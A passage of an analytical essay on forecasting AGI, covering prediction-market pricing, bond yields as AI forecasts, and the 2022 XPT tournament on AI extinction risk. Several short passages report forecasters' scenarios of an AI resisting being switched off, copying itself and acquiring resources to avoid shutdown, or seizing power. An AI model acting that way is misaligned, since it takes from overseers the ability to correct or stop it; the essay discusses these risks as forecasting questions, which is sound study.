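If the price stays steady and the bank pays 4%, Kalshi's interest narrows the four-year range for a 2% event from 1.7–16.2% to about 1.9–5%, and Polymarket's interest removes the range. But bank and bond rates have gone up. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) reports a two-year US Treasury yield of 4.86% in early December. At that return, the top of the range is about 8% on Kalshi and between 5% and 6% on Polymarket. For a trader who would otherwise hold shares returning 10%, the top of the range is still about 25% on Kalshi.

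The same calculation applies to actual AGI contracts. In June, Kalshi's contract on any company announcing AGI before 2031 cost 73 cents. If Kalshi paid no interest, a trader who could earn 4% a year elsewhere would have had no reason to trade if she put the probability between 68% and 87%. With the interest Kalshi pays, that range narrows to between 72% and 76%.

The exchanges calculate interest on a position's current market value. If a trader buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and the price drops to 25 cents, she earns interest on $250 rather than the $500 she paid. The interest is therefore less reliable than interest on a savings account, and she could also lose her whole stake.

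No market long enough to test the policy has settled since it began, so Maresca simulated one. He gave ten AI traders $10,000 each, along with good but imperfect private information about an event whose true chance was 5% or 95%. The event would settle in either four days or two years, and the traders could put their money into a safe asset or a risky one instead. Over 400 runs, the results were:

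| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in the market | 75% | 17% | 62% |
| Gap between buying and selling offers | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

The longer wait added 0.72 points of error, while a standard model had predicted an error of about 6 points. Interest removed about 83% of the added error. Maresca concludes that earlier research may have overstated the problem.

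That conclusion is too optimistic for AGI contracts. His traders were all well informed and none was betting for fun, so they easily found a price near the right one. He had also dropped the most cautious traders after a pilot because they hardly took part. In a real AGI market, enthusiasts may push the price away from a sensible level, and better-informed traders would then have to decide whether to bet against them. The fall in participation from 75% to 17% suggests that most wouldn't unless they earned interest.

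Fees and thin trading widen the range further. A fee of one cent per contract moves each limit out by a cent, which is a large change for a 2-cent contract. The gap between buying and selling offers has a similar effect. Polymarket's AGI contract is also so small that traders can make little money on it. Someone who could buy $1,000 of No at 88 cents, and was sure it was worth 93, would expect to make $57, which is little pay for an afternoon spent reading the rules.

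### What if the winnings are worthless?

Someone who wins a bet on AGI might be dead when the contract pays, or the exchange might no longer exist. If AGI instead brings great abundance, the winner can collect the money but has little use for it. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) calls these outcomes "doom" and "bliss" and shows that they affect asset prices in the same way, because wealth no longer matters in either case.

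Suppose a trader gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving before the deadline, and expects doom or bliss in 40% of the cases where it does. Her Yes contract is useful to her in 30% of possible futures, and a No contract would be useful in 50%. A fair price for Yes is then 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5 cents. In general, if p is the chance of AGI and w is the share of AGI futures in which money is worthless, the fair price is

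p(1 − w) / (1 − pw)

This is the probability of AGI among the futures in which money still matters, and it is always lower than p. For a likely event, the effect adds to the underpricing caused by tied-up money. For an unlikely event, the two effects work in opposite directions, so it's hard to say whether a 12-cent AGI contract is underpriced or overpriced.

Some traders, by contrast, might buy as insurance. A programmer who expects AGI to take her job may willingly overpay for a contract that pays out when she needs the money.

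The effect should be small on Kalshi and Polymarket, because a company could announce AGI and the contract could settle well before anything dramatic happened. It should be largest for a contract on human extinction, where nobody could collect on Yes. Yet a Manifold market once gave a 30% chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030, according to *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets*, a post by an economic adviser to the forecasting site PlayMoney. The post attributes such prices to tied-up capital and compares long-dated markets to meme stocks, where traders make money by guessing what other traders will do next.

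### Are interest rates a better market?

Government bonds trade in far larger amounts than any AGI contract, and some run for 30 years or more. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that bond prices already contain a forecast of AI progress. They consider "transformative AI", which either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or kills everyone. People who expect to be very rich or dead soon have little reason to save, and if many people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest.

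Economists summarise the link in a formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

r = ρ + σg

Here g is the growth rate and ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including for the chance that they won't live to see it. σ measures how much they want to keep their spending even over time. In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. Growth of 2% then gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. The actual 30-year real rate in the United States at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that investors either didn't expect transformative AI for decades or were making a mistake worth at least $1 trillion in US government bonds alone.

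The argument for using bonds rather than shares is that share prices could either rise or fall. Faster growth raises company profits, but higher interest rates make future profits worth less today, and a risk of extinction also lowers share prices. The economists show that in four countries with inflation-linked bonds, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth. But these records cover only a few decades, and both rates and growth were falling for much of that time, so the graphs contain fewer independent observations than they appear to.

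Real rates have risen a lot since 2022. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview with one of the three economists, gives a 30-year rate of 2.75% at the end of March. Kotok (2026), in *The Scott Bessent Trade*, reports 3.02% on 20 August. The 10-year rate was 2.91% on 2 December. In September, Chinn (2026) found in *Is It Real?* that expected inflation wasn't the main reason for this year's rise in 10-year yields.

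Halperin said in March that the 30-year rate was the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He thinks we can use rates to rule out that investors confidently expect 30% growth in the near future, but can hardly use them to tell whether investors expect 5% growth or today's 2% or 3%. He attributed the rise since the pandemic mainly to central banks fighting inflation. Technology companies' borrowing for data centres probably contributes too, but a company can do this without expecting AGI.

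Even a modest rise in interest rates could reflect a substantial expected chance of AGI. The 30-year rate rose by 1.4 percentage points between the end of 2022 and August 2026. If the whole rise came from investors expecting AGI to bring either catastrophe or extreme abundance, they would be putting the chance of one or the other at about 1.4% a year, or roughly one in three over 30 years.

Metaculus forecasters give strong AGI a 75% chance of arriving by October 2036. If they were certain it would bring either catastrophe or extreme prosperity, the 10-year interest rate should be about 15 percentage points higher than without AGI. If they gave such an outcome a one-in-five chance, the difference would be only 1.6 points, which nobody could distinguish from the other influences on interest rates.

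Metaculus growth forecasts are harder to reconcile with the bond market. A small group of forecasters there expected world growth of 7.4% a year five years after AGI. If growth stayed at 3% until late 2035 and at 7.4% after that, the formula would give a 30-year rate of about 7%, more than twice the actual rate. So bond investors seem to expect less from AI than these forecasters do, though the two groups may disagree more about AI's economic effects than about when AGI will arrive.

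### Can investors profit from expecting AGI?

An investor who expects AGI can bet that interest rates will rise, but she benefits only if other people come to agree with her while money still matters. If they realise only on the day AGI arrives, her profit is worthless. Nobody would then want to own the bet the day before, so nobody should buy it the day before that, and so on back to the present. Critics of the interest-rate argument conclude that well-informed investors won't correct the rate. These investors can save less and spend more of their own money, but tens of millions of people would have to do the same to change the rate visibly.

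The critics are right that rates could be slow to respond. But opinion may well change gradually, so early believers could sell at a profit long before AGI. They can also borrow at today's fixed rates and spend the money now. This works even if nobody else changes their mind, though lenders limit how much they can borrow.

A more serious problem is that economists disagree on whether expecting AGI should raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) quotes Nicholas Decker's argument that AI may create much better goods, such as far better televisions at today's prices. A dollar would buy more enjoyment in the future than now, giving people a reason to save more. New goods have appeared throughout history without making people value extra money more as they got richer, so this probably weakens the upward pressure on rates rather than reversing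 it. A treatment that added decades to life might be an exception.

Maresca has published models in which AI moves interest rates in opposite directions. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation* (2025), households compete to own wealth before AI arrives, which pushes interest rates up years in advance. In his 2026 model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The gains go largely to owners of risky assets, and the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds can expect to have less to spend.

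In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied bond yields around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by over 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which Metaculus's forecast date for strong AGI moved earlier. If Chow and his colleagues were right, yields should have risen at those times.

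The finding may not hold up. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 47 releases, many of them open models, which anyone can download. Yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open ones, and the average change across all releases was close to zero. He found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. He also noted that the original estimates, taken together, imply that AI releases in 2023 and 2024 lowered long-term yields by a surprisingly large 1.5 percentage points. Because there were so few releases and so much else moved bonds in the same weeks, neither study settles whether AGI news raises or lowers interest rates.

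Low rates are therefore reasonable evidence that most investors don't confidently expect explosive growth soon, but they are poor evidence of what year a system will pass a set of tests. A one-point change in rates is very weak evidence about AGI.

### What do play money and points avoid?

Forecasters on Metaculus don't put up any capital. Someone who thinks a 15% forecast should be 2% can enter 2% for free, so forecasters have a reason to correct errors of any size.

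Play money solves only part of the problem. Manifold's traders don't give up bank interest, but currency they tie up in a 2030 market can't earn a profit in a market that closes next week. A skilled trader who doubles her balance every few months on short questions would give up a return much higher than 4% by betting on a distant market, so she might ignore even large errors there.

Neither system pays people real money for correcting a forecast, and a company can't use either to insure against AGI. The rewards may also come too late to matter, since a place on a leaderboard, like money, would be useless after an AGI catastrophe.

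The PlayMoney adviser proposes giving forecasters who have done well on near-term questions more weight on distant ones. They would earn that weight quickly, without locking up money. The idea works only if short-range skill carries over to distant events. Even then, it may not improve accuracy much, since Metaculus's weighting by track record barely did.

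## Why did superforecasters and experts disagree in the 2022 tournament?

The XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, put superforecasters and experts on the same teams and paid them to persuade each other. After months of argument, the superforecasters still expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did, and the experts still put the chance of AI wiping out humanity by 2100 about eight times as high as the superforecasters did.

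### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were probably 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The institute published these two numbers the other way round, but Hadshar's table of AI risk forecasts includes 88 superforecasters. About 30 of the experts worked on AI. Most of the others studied nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or long-run risks in general.

Participants had to forecast the chances of various disasters by 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director described the tournament's four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts from every field. The organisers next merged these into mixed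 teams. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. Participants had to explain their forecasts throughout, and Karger thinks they wrote more than five million words.

Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay forecasters for accuracy, so for dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. For example, a participant who thinks AI has a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100 enters that number and also predicts what the superforecasters and the experts will answer. If she predicts 0.5% and 4%, and the groups answer 0.38% and 3%, she scores well regardless of her own forecast. The institute also offered prizes for good written explanations and tested bonuses for people who both persuaded others and accurately predicted their forecasts.

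Scoring participants on how well they predict each other's forecasts is meant to encourage accuracy. If they can't coordinate, their best guess at what other careful people will say should be the most accurate answer they can work out. But participants can also score well by knowing the other people. Polymarket's dispute votes rely on similar reasoning and have the same weakness. Superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so their higher scores may not mean better judgment about AI.

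### When did each group expect AGI?

The tournament's two questions about AGI were the one with four tests, which the organisers called "advanced AI", and the one about Nick Bostrom's verdict. These are both groups' medians in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*:

| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, with 90% interval | 2060 (2035–2120) | 2046 (2029–2097) | 2046 (2029–2100) |
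| Number answering | 32–34 | 23–24 | 9 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Number answering | 27–32 | 12–15 | 5 |

The AI experts' figures come from so few people that they deserve little weight. The institute's report received two outside evaluations, including The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). According to an AI-written comparison of the report's versions that The Unjournal later posted, the evaluators had related concerns and asked for more statistical measures and inference, but the journal version didn't add them.

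The wider group of experts, more than half of whom worked outside AI, gave almost the same answers as the AI specialists. If people expected AGI early because they knew about AI, the nuclear and biology experts' answers should have been closer to the superforecasters'.

Both groups also forecast later dates than the Metaculus crowd, which at the time expected weak AGI in 2028 and strong AGI in 2040. The XPT's four tests fall between weak and strong AGI in difficulty. The two groups disagreed by a similar amount on other measures of progress. For example, the AI experts expected an AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050.

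### How far apart were they on the danger?

The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. These are the median forecasts for AI:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
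| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The probability that experts gave to AI causing human extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters'. The ratio fell to 37 for extinction by 2050 and 8 for extinction by 2100, which suggests that the two groups disagreed partly about when AI would become dangerous.

Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, nearly twice their figure for AI. But they put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at only 0.074%, about a fifth of their figure for AI. They gave engineered pathogens a 0.01% chance of causing extinction, and natural events such as asteroid strikes about 0.004%. For extinction from any cause, the superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 6%, so AI accounted for a large part of the risk in both groups' forecasts.

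The groups also agreed on giving AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks. Superforecasters put nuclear risk ahead of AI only in the follow-up survey, when they divided an imaginary $50 billion in a world where nobody had yet spent anything on these risks.

As Karger admits, nobody knows how to get reliable answers about such small probabilities. In the institute's separate survey of the public, people gave estimates about a million times lower when the questions used odds ("1 in 1,000") than when they used percentages. An employee of the institute expected a much smaller effect on the tournament's participants, since most of the experts had already thought about these risks and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. But the two groups' estimates differ only by a factor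 of eight, so even a much weaker effect could matter if it was larger in one group than the other.

### What did they argue?

Each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments. By the end, most teams included both superforecasters and experts, so the summaries show why people gave high or low forecasts, but not always which group they belonged to.

People who expected AGI early pointed to the systems of 2022. One team listed Google's PaLM and Minerva, the program-writing AlphaCode and the image generator Imagen, and thought most AI researchers in 2012 would have considered all of them unlikely by 2022. Others relied on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that developers can reach AGI by making existing kinds of model bigger, without a theoretical breakthrough. DeepMind's Gato, a single model that could do many different tasks, seemed to show that generality was possible.

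Forecasters who argued for a later date pointed to the field's history. AI had been around for about 75 years, and people had repeatedly predicted success too soon. One team noted that earlier methods had also improved quickly before reaching their limits. The first half of an S-shaped curve looks like exponential growth, so forecasters can't tell from the curve alone when it will flatten. Another team thought AI would run short of training data, since most human behaviour isn't in digital form. Some also doubted that spending could keep growing at the same rate. On the trend of the time, the largest training run would have cost $200 billion by about 2024, more than any company could pay.

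Some arguments could support either earlier or later AGI. A war, for example, might start an AI arms race or destroy the industry that makes AI. One team suggested that we may live in a simulation whose operators won't let us build AGI.

Hadshar also quotes a team that doubted anyone would build a system specifically to pass the question's four tests. A developer might have to build a far superior system that could pass them incidentally, and even then, proving that it could win at *Montezuma's Revenge* "might not be top priority". Metaculus's weak AGI question has since gone much as the team predicted.

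The most common argument for a low extinction forecast was that killing nearly everyone is extremely difficult. Forecasters argued that an AI at war with a few governments would have no reason to hunt down the roughly two million people who live in the Sahara, or the perhaps 10,000 who belong to peoples with no contact with the rest of the world. One team compared these people to raccoons, which humans have never bothered to exterminate. Other forecasters expected the world's armed forces to fight back, or thought that governments would keep AI away from critical systems.

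Forecasters with higher estimates answered that an AI could kill everyone without hunting people down. For example, it could remove most of the oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from rusting, and everyone would die as a side effect. It might also invent weapons nobody has thought of yet. These forecasters expected people to hand over control of critical systems because AI would run them more efficiently. They also argued that an AI trying to maximise any reward would have a motive to stop humans from switching it off.

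The raccoon argument is a good reason to think extinction is much less likely than catastrophe, but it explains little of the disagreement between the groups. It hardly applies to the death of 10% of humanity, and the experts' forecast for that was still almost six times as high as the superforecasters'.

### Why didn't months of debate close the gap?

Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The superforecasters did move closer to one another. The spread (standard deviation) of their dates for advanced AI fell by 38% during the tournament, while the AI experts' spread rose by 35%. On the Bostrom question, the superforecasters' spread fell by 42% and the experts' tripled, though with five experts a single revision could have caused that increase.

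Superforecasters may have come to agree more because they learned from each other's arguments, or because they moved toward their team's average. Moving toward the average is usually a good habit in forecasting, but it won't correct a blind spot that everyone on the team shares, so growing agreement isn't necessarily a sign that they were getting closer to the truth.

The rewards encouraged participants to persuade others but gave them little reason to change their own minds. On a question about 2100, a participant could learn what the other group believed and earn a high reciprocal score for predicting it without changing her own forecast.

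Several participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, one said that an early forecast about pandemics had taken about 90 minutes, and that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, when the details were no longer fresh. This person had a dozen teammates, mostly anonymous, whose notes often seemed hastily written. Another participant wanted to set up calls because comment threads were a poor way to discuss such complicated subjects. Superforecasters and experts had been working for months by the time they met, and many were tired. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

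These complaints make weak engagement a plausible explanation, and the institute tested it in a second project. From April to May 2023, it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were very concerned about it spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

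At the start of the project, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Many of those who changed their forecasts said the project's arguments weren't the reason.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, which Karger considers good evidence against weak engagement. But one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out the first claim on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The omission is serious because multiplying the probabilities in a long chain of events gives a tiny risk of disaster if disaster requires the whole chain, but a large risk if survival does.

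Still, the second project fixed most of the problems participants had complained about, and the gap between forecasts barely narrowed. More time or better software would probably have helped the XPT's participants understand each other without bringing their forecasts much closer.

### Could events settle it sooner?

Participants in the collaboration also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change somebody's forecast for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, a group that evaluates AI models, or a similar organisation would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that a Yes would raise their forecast from about 0.1% to 1%. But they gave a Yes only about a 1% chance, so they expected the answer to leave their forecast almost unchanged.

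The median sceptic and the median concerned participant were 22.7 percentage points apart, and resolving one of the top cruxes would narrow that gap by only 1.2 points on average. This is partly to be expected, because if one question about the near future could settle the argument, and the two sides roughly agreed on how it would turn out, they wouldn't disagree so much now.

The groups also differed on what evidence would change their minds. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They would also change their forecasts if major powers went to war, perhaps because a war would speed up AI development. The sceptics would be swayed by lethal new technologies or an AI that tried to seize power.

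In the XPT, the participants with the highest and lowest forecasts of AI risk gave similar answers about what AI would do in the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

### Were the experts unusually worried people?

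The experts were volunteers, and many came from circles where concern about AI is common. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which reducing AI risk is a major cause, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

One critic argued that the tournament also selected experts for personality. Spending months on a forecasting contest is a normal hobby for a superforecaster but a strange choice for an academic with a full-time job, so academics who agree to it may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone. The high dropout rate could have strengthened this effect if the less worried experts were the ones who left. The critic had no personality tests to support the theory.

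The dates are better evidence of selection. A much broader 2022 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts had a median forecast of 2059 for machines that beat humans at every task. This is 13 years later than the XPT's experts expected advanced AI, and almost the same as the superforecasters' date. The survey asked about a harder achievement, which must account for part of the gap. But the gap still suggests that the tournament's experts had earlier dates than their field as a whole, which fits with the nuclear and biology experts giving the same dates as the AI specialists.

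People who think a danger is serious are more likely to make a career of studying it, so specialists may overrate their own subject. The nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war about seven times as high as the superforecasters did, though experts and superforecasters gave nearly identical chances of extinction from natural causes. The specialists may also have learned something that outsiders haven't, and the tournament couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

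Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on questions that would resolve too far in the future for them to be embarrassed by a wrong answer. They report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. The first finding is weak evidence, because an unbiased person who thinks that only very advanced AI is dangerous would also forecast low risk for a few years and high risk later. The second is harder to explain without bias, and is what we'd expect from people who mostly talk to others who share their fears.

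### Did the superforecasters know too little about AI?

Superforecasters had less reason than the experts to follow AI closely, and their forecasts sometimes reflected this. They expected the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, while the AI experts expected $65 million. In September 2024, Karger expected both figures to be too low, the superforecasters' by more.

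But ignorance of AI can't explain most of the gap on risk. The sceptics in the collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, with concerned experts there to correct them, and their median risk estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points. They also gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the mental work in at least 95% of economically relevant fields, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88%.

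The XPT's follow-up survey also suggests that dates for AGI were a small part of the disagreement. When participants were asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, which removes most of the argument about timing, the superforecasters' forecast of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' forecast was still six times the superforecasters', down from nine times, so most of the gap remained.

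### What happens after AGI

The two sides of the collaboration had very different expectations of what would happen once powerful AI exists. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The very low probability that XPT superforecasters gave to 15% economic growth also fits the view that AI will become very capable but companies and governments will adopt it slowly and under regulation.

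The groups nearly agreed about the risk over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or a severe drop in human wellbeing. That range is much broader than extinction alone, so the sceptics' figure doesn't mean they thought AI would probably kill everyone eventually. But their low figures for this century depended heavily on their belief that the world changes slowly.

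Both groups drew on history, so the common description of this as a dispute between people who rely on base rates (how often similar things happened in the past) and people who rely on theory is only partly right. The sceptics started from the fact that sudden transformations are rare and humanity has survived every new technology. The concerned group pointed out that many large mammals died out when humans reached new continents. The groups agreed about asteroids because there is only one obvious record to consult. For AI, forecasters have to judge which past events count as similar, and they can't settle that by consulting a historical record.

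The concerned group put more trust in arguments with several steps. One commenter on the collaboration thought this was unavoidable, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain how it will happen, while a sceptic can point out that it never has. Another replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one had not persuaded people chosen for their good judgment. That objection should lower confidence in the experts' 3%. It supports the superforecasters' 0.38% much less strongly, because their record comes from questions where assuming slow change is usually right.

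## Who was more accurate once the tournament's questions resolved?

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The experts did better on AI benchmarks, where both groups expected too little progress, but worse on two climate technologies, where both expected too much.

### How close were the two groups?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the tournament's most accurate group was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. If participants' scores follow a bell curve, someone that far above the middle of the field beats 57% of it.

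The comparison was fair to the experts because the institute compared superforecasters with experts answering questions in their own field. A climate scientist's guesses about nuclear weapons, for example, didn't lower the experts' accuracy.

The institute also gave the questions to educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. So the questions could separate good forecasters from poor ones, and the tie between the tournament's two groups doesn't mean that everybody was guessing. However, the public presumably spent much less time on the questions.

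### What did the groups expect from AI?

Four of the resolved questions were about AI benchmarks and contests. MATH is a set of competition problems, QuALITY tests whether a model has understood a long text, and MMLU is the 57-subject exam in Metaculus's strong question. The fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened, presumably meaning a result at least that good:

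| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The experts were less wrong, but they were still wrong: they thought each of these results was more likely not to happen.

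The logarithmic score shows what the difference on the Olympiad question costs. On Metaculus's Baseline scale, a forecaster who gave probability p to something that happened gets 100 × (1 + log₂ p) points:

Experts: 100 × (1 + log₂ 0.086) = −254

Superforecasters: 100 × (1 + log₂ 0.023) = −444

If no AI had won gold by then, the superforecasters would have earned 97 points and the experts 87. By forecasting 2.3% rather than 8.6%, the superforecasters risked 190 points to gain about 10. They would need about 20 similar questions to resolve "no" to make up for this miss, so the lower forecast is better only if such events happen less than 5% of the time. Under the Brier score, the ratio of potential loss to gain is similar, at about 17 to 1.

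The groups could tie overall partly because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who habitually gives low probabilities scores slightly better on each of them, so the superforecasters could lose heavily on a few AI questions and make up the difference on the others.

### Were the superforecasters just pessimistic about technology?

Both groups overestimated progress on two climate technologies, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much, and the experts 60 times as much.

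Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. We would see this pattern if people who work on a technology tend to be hopeful about it, whatever its real prospects. Expecting faster progress made the AI specialists more accurate than the superforecasters but the climate specialists less accurate. If hopefulness explains their forecasts, the AI specialists scored better partly through luck, and their score isn't proof that they understand where AI is going.

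Alternatively, the type of technology may matter more than the type of forecaster. Hydrogen plants and carbon-capture machines need permits, factories and years of investment, while a higher benchmark score needs only a better model. Two climate technologies aren't enough to establish this. But if forecasters do overestimate progress in hardware and underestimate it in software, their forecasts for Metaculus's strong AGI question, which requires both a robot and an exam result, could be either too early or too late.

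### How much do four AI questions prove?

Multiplying the ratios in the last column of the table gives a valid combined ratio only if the four outcomes are independent. If they were, together they would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' view as on the superforecasters', and a reader who had trusted the two groups equally should now be more than 98% sure that the experts have the better picture of AI.

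The four outcomes weren't independent, however. They all happened because language models got much better at working through problems, and two of them are also about mathematics. If the four always happened together, they would amount to a single question with a ratio between 2 and 4.

A ratio of 3 moves the reader's trust from 50:50 to 75:25 in the experts' favour. If she applied these weights to the chance that Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, which the superforecasters put at 20.5% and the AI experts at 46%, her blended forecast would rise from 33% to 40%. The change is useful, but it hardly settles whether to believe the superforecasters' date of 2060 for advanced AI or the experts' date of 2046.

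The four results are better evidence that both groups underestimated AI progress. However closely the outcomes are linked, the chance of all four can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one. So if we treat each group's forecasts as one person's beliefs, the superforecasters gave what happened at most a 2.3% chance, and the experts gave it at most 8.6%. This is a reason to suspect that both groups' AGI dates are too late, though a model can do very well on exams and still lack other abilities that AGI requires.

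### Why couldn't forecasters beat a simple rule?

The institute also compared its participants with two mechanical rules. The first assumes that nothing will change, so next year's hydrogen price will equal this year's and an event that hasn't happened yet won't happen. The second extends the current trend. The individual forecasters did not beat either rule.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecast, which on a bell curve means it beat roughly 84% of them. But there is only weak evidence that the median outperformed the no-change rule, and none that it outperformed trend extrapolation.

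According to the institute, such rules did well because many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. The no-change rule is useless for forecasting AGI, because it predicts every year that AGI won't arrive and will be wrong only in the year it does.

Trend extrapolation is more promising, but the forecaster has to choose what to extend and on what scale. If an AI's score on a difficult benchmark goes from 2% to 4% in a year, three years later it will be at 10% if it keeps gaining two points a year, or 32% if it keeps doubling. Todd names the choice of scale as one of his own mistakes in early 2025. He also couldn't tell whether AI would stay on the faster trend that began in 2024 or return to the older one, so he often forecast something halfway between. AI stayed on the faster trend. He had expected a score of 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and AI had reached 94%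 by September 2026.

The success of these rules is a reason to trust a group's median over the date of any one forecaster, however impressive that person's record or job title. It should also make readers suspicious of a forecast that departs from a well-measured trend, unless the forecaster gives a good reason. It doesn't help readers choose between the superforecasters' AGI date and the experts'.

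### Does a good short-run record make a long-run view more credible?

The tournament's organisers had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose forecasts for 2100 deserved more trust. They divided participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and compared the quarters' estimates of long-term risk. They found no consistent pattern, and the correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero and statistically insignificant.

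In this data, people with better records didn't lean toward any particular view of the long run, which weakens the usual argument for preferring the superforecasters' late date, that they have a good record. The four AI questions offer some support for the experts' early date, but they are too few and too alike to count for much. The comparison was also about risks rather than AGI dates, so it bears on the dates only indirectly.

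The near-zero correlation makes a strong link unlikely, but the study could have missed a modest one. With 169 people, a correlation has to be about 0.15 before researchers can distinguish it from chance. Luck also affects accuracy on 38 questions, which makes any real link look weaker. If half of the variation in accuracy scores was luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as about 0.14, just too small to detect. The participants were also all fairly good forecasters, which leaves less variation in which to detect a link.

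A similar doubt applies to AI forecasters. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that they equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. He thinks the next step is to learn how that success decays on other kinds of question. If it decays quickly, asking a very accurate AI for the date of AGI won't solve the problem the tournament had.

### Have forecasters kept underestimating AI?

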